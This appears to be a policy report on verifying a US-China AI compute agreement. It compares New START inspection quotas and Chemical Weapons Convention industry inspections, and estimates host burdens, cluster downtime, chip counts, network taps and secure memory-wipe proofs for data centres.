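The United States and Russia each made all 18 permitted inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) reports that the United States had made 14 and Russia 12 by 18 October 2012, with more than three months of the second treaty year left. The usual figure for the two countries' combined total is 328 inspections. Nine full years at 36 a year would come to 324, so both sides must have used nearly all their permitted inspections before the pause.

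The United States and Russia also tracked each other's pace of inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that the two countries often inspected each other within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An equal quota makes such tracking easy, because each side can quickly see whether it is getting as much access as it gives.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. An official whom Gunsauls quotes said the two-week pause stretched to a year and a half before the American teams were ready to resume, and by then Russia was not ready. On 28 February 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data. The United States responded on 1 June by withholding most of its own notifications and refusing Russian inspections on its territory (U.S. State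 Department, 2023).

The treaty expired in February 2026, and its inspection rights lapsed with it. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, and they had opened no negotiations by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

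### Whether 18 inspections could replace 28

New START's predecessor, the START I treaty of 1991, allowed 28 quota inspections a year. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, lists 15 to check declared data and suspect sites, 10 to check warheads, and 3 to check former facilities. Supporters of New START argued that its smaller quota gave the same assurance, because each Type One visit combined a data check with a warhead check. If each Type One visit is counted as two inspections, New START also allowed 28 a year.

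| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Quota visits a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | About 70 | 35 |
| Visits per site | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Visits per site, counting each Type One visit twice | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The site numbers come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), which concluded that the United States could verify the new treaty as confidently as the old one. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) repeats his claim, but it is true only with the double counting. Counting each visit once gives an increase of 29%.

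The comparison also leaves out START I inspections that had no yearly quota. Inspectors visited every declared facility in the treaty's first months to establish a baseline. They could also check mobile missiles returning from exercises and confirm each elimination of weapons as it happened. Under New START, visits to confirm eliminations counted toward the quota of eight Type Two inspections. Access therefore fell by more than ten visits a year.

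For warheads, though, there is a good case that New START gave as much assurance as START I. Both treaties allowed ten warhead checks a year, but New START's were more informative. Its inspectors checked the actual number of warheads on a missile, while START I inspectors could confirm only that the missile carried no more than the maximum for its type.

Critics thought ten checks a year were too few. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists responded with a calculation, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces. If Russia put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and lied about it, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one such missile. If it cheated on 20%, the chance would be about 89%. Oelrich chose 10% because he thought a smaller difference would not matter militarily. If Russia cheated on 1%, the same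 formula gives a chance of less than 10%, so his defence depends on small violations being harmless.

The case is weaker for missiles outside the declared force. Under START I, American inspectors stayed permanently outside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The plant was fenced, and every vehicle big enough to carry a missile had to leave through a single gate with scales and measuring equipment. New START replaced this with 48 hours' notice before a missile left a plant, so that the United States could watch by satellite. Woolf reports the objection that the United States had lost its independent count of new missiles, and the reply that Russia was by then adding only six or seven a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s.

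The quota could also be smaller because inspectors already knew Russian systems. Kenneth Myers, who directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, gave this as one reason for needing fewer inspections, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. New START's baseline came from 15 years of work under START I. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have no such baseline, so its negotiators should be wary of starting with 18 visits. They could instead copy START I and let inspectors visit every declared site once before the quota begins.

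The years without inspections offer a partial test of what the visits had contributed. The U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but it could not tell whether Russia had exceeded 1,550 warheads by a small number (*Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025). This fits the idea that satellites and other intelligence catch large violations and inspections help detect smaller ones. However, Russia had also stopped sending data, so nobody can say how much of the uncertainty came from the missing visits.

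### A quota for data centres

Suppose the United States and China copied New START's number, and each allowed the other 18 visits a year to its declared data centres. If the inspecting party draws a site at random for each visit, the chance that a given site among *N* receives at least one visit in the year is:

1 − (1 − 1/N)¹⁸

| Declared sites | Average visits per site | Chance of a visit in a year | Average years between visits | Visits a year needed to match New START's rate |
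|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 60% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 41% | 1.9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 17% | 5.6 | 51 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 6% | 17 | 154 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 56 | 514 |

With 35 sites, a ban on repeat visits would raise each site's chance of being inspected in a given year from 41% to 51%, but a site inspected in January could then break the agreement for the rest of the year without risking another inspection. New START allowed a second visit to the same facility in a year, so staff at a base could not rule out another inspection after the first.

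Applying New START's inspection rate to 300 sites would require 154 visits a year, or about three a week. This would be impossible under the rule of one inspection at a time if each visit took the full time allowed for naming the site, travelling, inspecting and leaving. Each visit would then last about four days, so only about 90 would fit into a year.

By Oelrich's arithmetic, if a tenth of 300 data centres were breaking the rules and inspectors always recognised a violation, 18 random visits in a year would find at least one violation with a probability of 85%. The chance is much lower if a state uses a single site to train one forbidden model. The illustrative site with 10,000 accelerators could train one in 30 days, and the chance that inspectors would visit it at any point in the year is only 6%. If the evidence disappears when the run ends, the visit must also fall within those 30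 days, which reduces the chance to about 0.5%.

Random selection is the worst case, since an inspecting party would use satellite images, chip sales and other intelligence to choose its targets. It could make nine of its 18 visits to the 20 largest sites, which would then average 0.45 visits each, while the other 280 would average 0.03. This is sensible if large sites pose most of the danger, but a state that knew the policy would have a reason to use the smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart's example of a worrying contribution was only 5,000 chips.

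The burden on hosts doesn't fall just because inspections are less likely. If each of 300 data centres kept a three-person treaty office like Minot's, 900 people would be preparing for 18 inspections. Companies might prefer a small central team that travels to whichever site the inspectors name, but the team would have to arrive within 24 hours and know the building well enough to escort the inspectors.

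### How data centres differ from missile bases

Governments own missile bases, so a government that signed New START could order its officers to admit inspectors, but most data centres belong to companies. A state would need laws that oblige these companies to admit foreign inspectors, and it would have to decide how to treat customers whose work runs on the same machines. A national quota also gives little protection to any one company, because the inspecting party could spend most of its visits on the firm it most wants to learn about. Negotiators could add a limit per site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for many privately owned plants, but a company with ten sites might want a limit per owner too.

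The number of sites can also change quickly. New START set its quota for shrinking forces, while companies can add a hall of accelerators within months. If a country went from 100 declared sites to 200, a fixed quota of 18 would halve the average number of visits per site. Setting the quota as a share of declared sites would avoid this but make the burden less predictable. It would still miss growth inside existing sites unless the formula also included computing capacity.

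Inspectors under New START could ignore any container too small to hold a missile or one of its main parts, but accelerators are small enough that almost any box, cupboard or van could hold some. A freeze on movement would therefore interrupt far more ordinary business at a data centre than it did at a missile base, where most deliveries could continue once inspectors had cleared the larger vehicles.

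Software is even harder to freeze. A missile crew that removed warheads in the hour before the restrictions began would run a serious risk of detection by satellite, but an AI operator could stop a training run and delete its records in minutes. An AI agreement would therefore need to forbid deleting records at all times and require copies that the host cannot alter. Inspectors could then check those copies against the machines during a visit.

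### Visits or permanent monitoring

The best argument for a quota is that, like the IAEA's unannounced inspections, it provides a lot of deterrence with little access. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START negotiations, made this argument to the Senate. Between visits, no foreign inspectors or equipment remain on the host's premises, which matters a good deal to a company with trade secrets.

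An inspection quota could work well at a few dozen large sites if the agreement limits only the number and location of chips. Moving thousands of accelerators takes time and leaves traces, so a visit every year or two would make a false declaration risky.

Limits on use need something closer to the permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk gate, because a violation can begin and end between two visits. A network tap or a power sensor could record every day of the year without a crew living outside the building. At Votkinsk, months could pass without a missile to inspect, according to one inspector's recollection cited by Woolf. But the gate gave a true count of what left the plant, which random visits could not have done. The drawbacks are that the host is constantly exposed and both sides have to worry about tampering with the equipment.

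For AI, combining monitoring devices with a small quota of visits looks more promising than using either alone. The devices would detect changes in use, and inspectors would use the visits to examine the devices, count chips and follow up on odd readings. Negotiators would have to settle whether a visit prompted by an alarm counts towards the quota. If it does, a host could use up the inspectors' visits by causing false alarms early in the year. If it doesn't, the host no longer knows the maximum number of visits in advance, which was the main attraction of a quota. The IAEA doesn't count its special inspections towards a quota, but it has to consult the state first, and a data centre's operator could destroy a lot of evidence in that time.

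## Interference with commercial operations and chemical industry inspections

Interference means the effects of an inspection on a company's business, apart from lost computing time. A quota limits how often inspectors may visit, but it doesn't show how much ordinary work each visit interrupts. Engineers, lawyers and security staff spend hours on the visit instead of their usual jobs. The company may also have to close rooms or postpone deliveries and repairs, which may cause it to break promises to customers.

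The best evidence on interference comes from the chemical industry, because inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly visit private firms. The convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Many of their ingredients also have peaceful uses, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories to check that nobody is diverting them to weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment's study of the likely effects on industry, reported that large American chemical companies supported the treaty but feared industrial espionage and higher costs than officials assumed.

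### What counts as undue interference

The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the operation of facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II* is more specific. Inspectors must cause the least possible inconvenience to the state and disturbance to the site, and must not affect the site's safety or unnecessarily hamper or delay its operation. They may not run any of the plant's equipment. If they need to see a process working, they ask the plant's representative, who must carry out the request as far as possible.

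Neither text sets a limit in hours or money. Whether interference is undue depends on what the inspectors need to find out and whether they could do so with less disruption. Stopping a production line for an hour may be acceptable if nothing else would answer a legitimate question, but even ten minutes may be undue if the plant's records would have given the same answer. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a plant could refuse an unsafe or unduly disruptive request, provided it found another way to satisfy the inspectors.

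Inspectors have the right to work around the clock, but in practice they try to keep to the plant's normal hours, according to the UK government's guide for hosts, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. They may also change the order of their visit if a plant manager is available only on certain days. Sampling can interrupt production, but by February 2006 inspectors had taken samples in only two industry inspections worldwide, both times at the inspected state's request, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

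In the first 18 months of inspections in the United States, US officials and OPCW teams disagreed several times about how much access the treaty required them to give inspectors. They resolved these disputes by starting visits with a full tour and agreeing more clearly where a "plant site" begins and ends. The inspectors also got better at explaining why they wanted to see a particular area. An AI inspectorate would start without these practices, so its first visits would probably cause more disputes than later ones.

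### Limits for each type of site

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and ingredients with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which a weapons maker can turn into mustard agent. Schedule 3 contains chemicals, such as phosgene, that industry uses in large quantities but that armies have also used as weapons. The convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals with equipment that a state might convert to weapons production.

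| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site |
| Maximum duration | No limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Visits per site in a year | No fixed limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
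| Visits per country in a year | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Shared limit of 3 plus 5% of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower | Same shared limit as Schedule 3 |
| Access to records | Yes | Yes | By agreement | By agreement |
| Sampling | Allowed | A normal part of the inspection under the treaty, though occasional in practice | Optional | Optional |

The time limits exclude the opening briefing and up to 24 hours at the end for writing up the findings. The host can also agree to an extension.

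The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* exempts small Schedule 2 plants from inspection, with thresholds of between 10 kilograms and 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. At plants above the threshold, inspectors can look at the areas where raw materials arrive, the pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. After the first inspection, the state and the OPCW normally conclude a facility agreement that sets out how inspectors will work at that site. The facility agreement or the rules of managed access govern access to other parts of the site.

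Access at lower-risk sites depends much more on consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, inspectors at a Schedule 3 site need the state's agreement to read records, enter areas outside the declared plants or send samples to an outside laboratory. At other chemical production facilities, the state may manage access even to the plants under inspection, according to the rules reprinted in Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for the officials who escort inspectors, describes visits to these facilities as usually resembling a site tour.

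The shared country limit is an interesting model for data centres because it grows with the number of sites, up to a cap. A country with 100 declared sites can receive at most eight such inspections a year, one with 300 can receive 18, and one with 340 or more can receive 20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) lists the American limit as 20. Under this model, a country with 300 data centres would face at most 18 visits a year, the same as under New START's quota, but with a guarantee that no site would receive more than two.

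These limits don't apply to challenge inspections, which any member state can request at any site in another member state, declared or not. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team may work day and night for up to 84 hours. According to the UK government, no state has requested one. The record of modest interference therefore comes entirely from routine visits, in which the host hasn't been accused of anything. An AI regime that often sent inspectors to investigate suspicions would be harder on companies.

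### A visit to a British plant

Suppose the OPCW selects a British factory that makes 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year for inspection. At least five days before the inspectors arrive, the OPCW notifies the UK's National Authority, an office in the energy department. The office immediately calls the person who submits the factory's declarations. It then confirms in writing who is coming, when they will arrive and what they want to check.

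The company now has to collect many documents. The UK government's checklist includes site maps, organisation charts, product lists, proof of who owns the site (a telephone bill may be enough), and records of production, sales, purchases, maintenance and waste. The company also has to decide which information is confidential, find two rooms and make sure that the right managers are at work. This is much easier for a company that has appointed a liaison officer and kept its records in order.

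A team of two to four inspectors lands at one of six designated airports. British officials check their passports, written instructions and equipment, which travels in sealed bags. The officials must then get the team to the factory within 12 hours of landing. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down usually go with the inspectors, so the factory may host as many British officials as foreign inspectors.

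The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours, although one hour is usually enough. The inspectors know little about the factory when they arrive, because the declarations don't describe its manufacturing processes. After the briefing, they set up their computers in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave it. The UK government also asks hosts to provide a telephone, a shredder and a fax line.

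After an optional tour, the inspectors agree on a plan with the company and walk through the site. They visit the declared plant, its control room, laboratories and warehouses, and often the fire station and first-aid room. A factory that secretly made nerve agents might need unusual alarms, protective clothing or medicines, so an ordinary first-aid room is useful evidence that the factory doesn't make them. Employees accompany the inspectors everywhere, and managers explain what each area is for.

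Next, the inspectors compare the declaration with the records behind it. For production, the sum is simple:

opening stock + amount produced = transfers + closing stock

Any difference needs an explanation, such as waste or material left in a drum. At a Schedule 2 site, the calculation covers the current year and the three before it. For Schedule 3 sites, the British guide tells companies to expect the calculation for the previous year, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* tells American companies that spot checks should be enough. Staff workload can therefore vary between countries under the same treaty.

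Finally, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings, and the company checks them for mistakes and commercial secrets. The team leader signs the final version and a British official countersigns it, normally within a day of the end of the inspection. Before the team leaves, British officials make sure the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent.

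Small discrepancies, such as an outdated company name, are common and have few consequences. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which inspectors may report if the plant lacks adequate records or hasn't let them see enough. Such a finding is very rare, but it casts doubt on the whole country's compliance, and in Britain the company could face prosecution. A host therefore has a strong reason to prepare more thoroughly than the treaty requires.

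A measure of interference should include the time a company spends preparing for an inspection. As a hypothetical example, if five employees each spent two days preparing and two days on the visit, the company would use 20 staff-days, compared with six inspector-days for a team of three.

### Fewer inspections than planned

The OPCW used to carry out 241 industry inspections a year. Its member states "temporarily" approved only 200 for each of 2024 and 2025, and expected to return to 241 in 2026 (OPCW, 2023). Instead, they approved 210 for 2026 and postponed the return to 241 until 2027 (OPCW, 2025). Over the three years, they approved 113 fewer inspections than at the old rate. They also left the 2027 budget open to revision during 2026.

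Member states were trying to keep the OPCW's budget within "zero nominal growth", meaning no increase in cash terms even if prices rise, and the revised figures for 2026 had room for only 210 inspections. India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, that the organisation could stay within the limit and still carry out 241. It repeated its case to all the member states in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*. India regarded 241 as a return to normal rather than an increase, and wanted savings to come from administration. It also suggested using late payments and other leftover funds from 2024 if money ran short in 2027.

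India was right that inspections are central to the OPCW's work, but its statements don't include the detailed figures needed to judge whether the OPCW could afford 241 visits in 2026. The dispute also shows that a treaty's limits on visits can be a poor guide to the number hosts will receive. The burden on companies fell after 2023 because of the OPCW's budget, not because of any change in the risk from chemical plants. An AI inspectorate could easily end up with generous rights of access and, likewise, too little money to use them.

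### What a visit costs the company

Estimates of the host's costs vary enormously, partly because they describe different kinds of sites.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US trial inspection | 1989 | One company's report of 100 hours of preparation | $10,000 |
| US Defense Department | 1993 | Official estimate for large, complex sites with secret or highly proprietary work | $200,000 to $500,000 |
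| Bureau of Industry and Security forecast | 1999 | Forecast before American inspections began | About $53,000 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security average | 2006 | Reports from inspected companies | About $24,000 |

The four figures are not adjusted for inflation. The 1999 figure is calculated from the bureau's statement that the average of $24,000 was 55% lower than it had first expected.

The 2006 average is the most useful because it comes from real inspections. The United States had hosted 67 by then, and the law required companies to report what each one cost. Companies must still report the total but don't have to divide it into categories, according to *Report of inspection-related costs* in the eCFR, an online version of the US regulations. Nobody can tell from the average how much went on staff time, lawyers or lost production. The bureau also had some interest in showing that its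 help had made inspections cheaper.

The average leaves out the government's own effort. The bureau was planning to shrink the American host teams, which typically had six to eight people plus someone from the FBI. It had also made 81 advisory visits to companies, more than the number of inspections, and had sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments, or 110 for every inspection. For many companies, the paperwork must have been a larger burden than the inspections.

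The early forecasts were mostly too high. The Office of Technology Assessment expected teams of six to ten inspectors, about three times the size of today's teams. It also suspected that the Defense Department had exaggerated its costs, because some expenses, such as covers for equipment, occur only once and staff become more efficient with practice. AI companies' first estimates may be too high for the same reasons.

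But the Defense Department's figure is more relevant to AI companies than the $24,000 average. It was meant for sites where secrets are everywhere and staff have to train escorts, cover equipment and rehearse. A data centre where a leading AI company trains its newest model is more like one of those sites than like a factory making an ordinary solvent. The company might also shut down or move some of its work before a visit, which the Office of Technology Assessment identified as a rare but expensive choice for chemical firms.

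### A data centre with many tenants

The chemical precedent is hardest to apply to a cloud data centre, where many customers rent computing power from one operator. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, for example, an AI developer might rent a separate hall with 6,000 of them, while 200 smaller customers share the other 4,000.

In the United States, a chemical plant's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge can consent to an inspection, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. Consent covers every area, object and record that the inspectors need, except some export-controlled information. If the company doesn't consent within four hours of receiving the notice, the bureau asks a court for an administrative warrant.

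Under a similar rule for AI, the cloud operator could probably admit inspectors to the whole building. The developer might count as the occupant of its own hall and want a say. The 200 customers would probably have no say, and the operator couldn't consult them all in four hours. But the operator may have promised to keep customers' data confidential, and it may be unable to read data they have encrypted. A national law would have to specify which of these promises the operator may break, and cloud companies would need to change their contracts before inspections began.

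The chemical rules partly solve the problem of missing records by requiring a plant's previous owner to supply old records that the new owner doesn't have. A law on AI inspections could likewise require customers to supply records that the operator lacks. This would extend the burden to many companies that own no accelerators, some of them in other countries.

American courts might also consider how the inspectors chose the site. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a judge can issue an administrative warrant when officials select a business under a neutral plan, but a search based on suspicion needs stronger evidence. The OPCW's partly random selection of Schedule 3 sites fits the idea of a neutral plan fairly well. AI inspectors with a small quota would want to follow intelligence leads, which would make it harder to get a warrant if a company refused entry. Lawyers disagreed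 even about the chemical case in 1993, so an AI treaty would need its own legal analysis.

Several businesses may share one fenced chemical complex, but American rules limit how many of them an inspection disturbs. The rules define a plant site as whatever is under one operator's control, regardless of who owns it, so inspectors can concentrate on the declared business and leave its neighbours mostly alone. They may still look at shared facilities, such as a warehouse or medical centre.

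The developer's hall is much like a separate chemical plant. It has its own door, a fixed set of machines and one main user, so inspectors could count chips there without disturbing the other 200 customers. The shared halls have no fixed boundaries between customers, because software can move a customer's work between machines within minutes and many customers may use the same storage and network. Inspectors could still count the chips in the shared halls as one unit, but they couldn't check one customer's computing by closing off part of the room.

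A random sample of 299 chips across the whole site would include about 120 from the shared halls. Reading labels on the outside of machines might disturb only the escorts. If inspectors had to open machines, the operator would first need to warn customers and move their work, and perhaps compensate them for interruptions. Technicians might also have to postpone repairs in the same rows.

A short chip count need not disrupt deliveries much. Unlike New START inspections, routine chemical inspections don't freeze all movement. At the failure rate in Avellar and Grunewald's example, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so a one-day freeze would usually delay at most one replacement. A freeze could cost much more at a site still under construction, where lorries may bring new racks every day and builders are working to a deadline.

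### Managed access and AI secrets

Chemical companies worried most about trade secrets, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Its answer was managed access and careful preparation. A company can cover equipment, put away unrelated papers, log off computers or let fewer inspectors into a sensitive room. It can also let inspectors choose a filing cabinet or a few documents at random, from which it then removes confidential details unrelated to the treaty.

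If a plant uses a secret catalyst, inspectors can sample the raw material and the finished product, but not the mixture in between. US officials have also prepared "blinding" software for chemical analysis, which restricts which chemicals the instruments test for, so inspectors learn whether a banned chemical is present without getting a full list of everything else in the sample.

AI companies can object that their secrets are harder to cover. A stolen chemical recipe is of limited use without a factory, but a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be run on any suitable computers. Even the cabling can reveal how a company connects its machines. If inspectors come to check what a cluster has been computing, the company can't simply cover the computation.

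Managed access answers the objection well for a chip count. Inspectors need serial numbers and perhaps a test of the chip's identity, and they can get both without seeing an AI model. The company could turn off screens, hide cables and have its own staff operate the equipment. British officials already check chemical inspectors' computers before the inspectors leave, and New START inspectors counted covered warheads without learning how the warheads worked. A data centre would need stricter rules about electronic devices, but the basic task is similar.

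Checks on use would need something more like the blinding software. Recomputation could work similarly if the trusted machine showed inspectors only whether the results matched. This is promising in principle, but no inspectorate has used it on a rival state's most valuable models in a working data centre. Both sides would have to trust the machine, and the inspectors would also need to know that the company had given it genuine records. Experience with covers and locked rooms in chemical plants can't show whether either condition would be met.

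The UK government advises chemical companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests for information. A leading AI company would use it routinely, since almost everything except the chips' serial numbers might be sensitive. Negotiators could reduce the suspicion by agreeing in advance what the company may hide at each site, as the OPCW and governments do in facility agreements. They would also have to agree what the company must show instead, because if it could hide everything sensitive, inspectors could check little beyond the number of chips.

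## Cluster downtime and computing capacity lost to verification

An AI company's largest burden may be the computing it loses, which inspector-days and staff-days do not measure. Cluster downtime is the time when verification prevents accelerators from doing the host's work, including time spent stopping and restarting. Verification overhead is the share of computing capacity that verification uses or slows while the cluster keeps running.

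Verification causes downtime when a host stops its machines, perhaps for an afternoon, so that inspectors can check them, and overhead when the host runs slightly slower software all year so that inspectors can reproduce its results. Even a 1% overhead over a year wastes as much computing as stopping the whole cluster for about 88 hours.

### The price of an idle hour

The cost of downtime is a simple product:

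cost = accelerators idled × hours idle × price per accelerator-hour

Downtime lasts from when the host starts shutting down its jobs until they are back at full speed. If a check stops all 10,000 accelerators at a site for one hour, and the host needs two more hours to reload its software and models, the site loses 30,000 accelerator-hours, only a third of them during the check itself. A training run also loses any progress it has made since its last save.

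An inspection may idle more accelerators than the inspectors examine. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators exchange results after every step, so if one server goes offline and no spare is ready, the others wait.

An hour of computing can be priced at rental rates, which vary a lot by chip. NVIDIA's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices can change quickly. The cloud company Nebius raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

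A host could instead count lost sales, which may come to much more. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of 256 H100-class accelerators that produce 50 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, sold at $2 per million. Revenue is $100,000 a day, or about $16 per accelerator-hour, six times the October rent. A host with spare machines would lose less than the rent, because it could move the work to them. Anyone publishing a figure for downtime should therefore state which price they used.

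### Which checks stop work

| Activity | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers on the outside of machines | Nothing | – |
| Checking a chip's cryptographic identity | Nothing, if the check runs when the machine starts up anyway | – |
| Opening a server to look at its chips | That server, and any job that can't run without it | Minutes to an hour |
| Removing a chip | The server during the swap, then the missing chip until a spare goes in | An hour to several days |
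| Fitting a network tap | The link, and any machines with no other route | Once, at installation |
| Wiping memory | Every machine in the group | 43 minutes to more than a day, plus restarting |

The times for opening servers and removing chips are assumptions, and the times for wiping are engineering estimates.

The computing capacity lost to a chip count depends on whether the inspection stops only the servers being opened or the whole site. In the sample of 299 chips from a site with 10,000, each chip might sit in a different server with eight accelerators. If inspectors have to open all 299 servers and each is off for half an hour, the host loses about 1,200 accelerator-hours, worth $11,000 at the B200 price. But if the whole site is working on one training run that halts for the full 25 hours of checking, the loss is 250,000 accelerator-hours, or $2.4 million. The host can avoid most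 of this loss by keeping spare servers ready or by letting inspectors open machines during planned maintenance.

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would spare the host a visit. The inspecting party would draw serial numbers from a central registry, and owners would send in those chips at short notice. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out.

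If the host has a spare chip and the swap takes an hour, each request idles eight accelerators for that hour, which costs $76. If the host has no spare and the whole server is idle for a week, the request costs about $12,800. For 299 chips, the totals are $23,000 with spares and $3.8 million without. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government keep a stock of chips to lend to owners, which would remove most of the higher cost.

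The plan would work less well between rivals. A host that distrusts the inspecting party may not want to reinstall a chip that has spent days in its custody. Discarding 299 chips at the earlier assumed price of $30,000 each would cost about $9 million. In newer machines with several accelerators on one board, a request for one chip may also take the others on its board out of service. The embassies that receive the chips would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a switched serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few places where the risk of smuggling is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

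Fitting a network tap interrupts the link it will monitor. On many optical links, a technician can insert a passive splitter, which sends part of the light to a second cable. Links that use the cheaper multimode fibre probably need new transceivers first. Copper links are harder to tap because nobody can passively split an electrical signal at the speeds these links run. Cankaya expects hardware for tapping them to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

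Cankaya estimates that the parts needed to tap every outside connection of a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost $885,000, even if traffic is 100 times the expected level. One idle hour there would cost about $550,000 at the hourly H100 price, so two idle hours during installation would cost more than the parts. If a site has several outside connections, installers could fit the taps one at a time while the site keeps running.

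### How a memory wipe works

Wiping memory is the most disruptive item in the table. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the engineering firm's first experiments with it, in 2026.

Inspectors would want to wipe machines' memory and disks because checking declared work doesn't reveal work the host hasn't declared. Between two declared jobs, a machine could spend hours training a secret model and store the unfinished result in memory or on disk until training could resume. A wipe destroys that result and forces the host to reload its machines, and network taps can record what comes in.

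The inspecting party needs to confirm that the host's memory is empty, and Amodo wants it to be able to do so without trusting the host's hardware. The method is a proof of secure erasure, in which the host must fill all of its memory with numbers it couldn't have predicted. The inspecting party then asks for the numbers at random locations. If the host has kept all of them, it has no room for anything else.

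Amodo calculates that sending enough numbers to fill 500 terabytes, its figure for a full rack, would take two to three hours on a 400-gigabit link. It therefore sends only a short starting value, from which the machine computes the rest using a method that Bursuc and colleagues developed. A host could then try to cheat by keeping its secret data, discarding some of the numbers and recomputing them when asked. To prevent this, the method makes the numbers slow to recompute and gives the host very little time to reply.

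Each memory location receives a number, or label, that depends on earlier labels:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here *n* is the location, *p₁* to *pₖ* are the earlier locations linked to it, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output. Nobody can compute a label without first computing the ones it depends on. Labels near the start are quick to rebuild, so the machine stores only "robust" labels, which take at least γ hashes to rebuild. The proof is secure when *q*, the number of hashes a cheating host can compute within the time limit, is less than γ.

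Amodo cautiously allowed one millisecond for each reply, although an honest machine needs only about 100 nanoseconds to read its memory, plus a few microseconds for the network. Amodo's test processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so a cheat could compute 40,900 in a millisecond. γ has to be a power of two, and the next one above 40,900 is 65,536.

The accelerators have separate memory and are much faster at some kinds of hashing, so an operator could cheat by using them to help the processor. Amodo therefore used one hash function for the accelerators' memory and another, which runs well on ordinary processors, for the rest.

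### 43 minutes or a whole day

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The program wiped more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. The hardest part was overwriting nearly everything without crashing the operating system, which has to stay in memory while the wipe runs.

The engineers then timed the hashing on server hardware, a 32-core AMD processor and an NVIDIA H200 accelerator. They scaled up the results to estimate figures for a compute tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, but they didn't wipe one.

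Filling 130 gibibytes with robust labels takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each, but the machine has to calculate 9.1 trillion and discard nearly all of them. Calculating them in a single sequence would take more than 60 hours. Amodo shortened the job by dividing the memory into small chunks, each with its own shorter chain of labels, and by running 32 processor threads at once. It estimates that filling the working memory of a GB200 tray, including the memory on the accelerators, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

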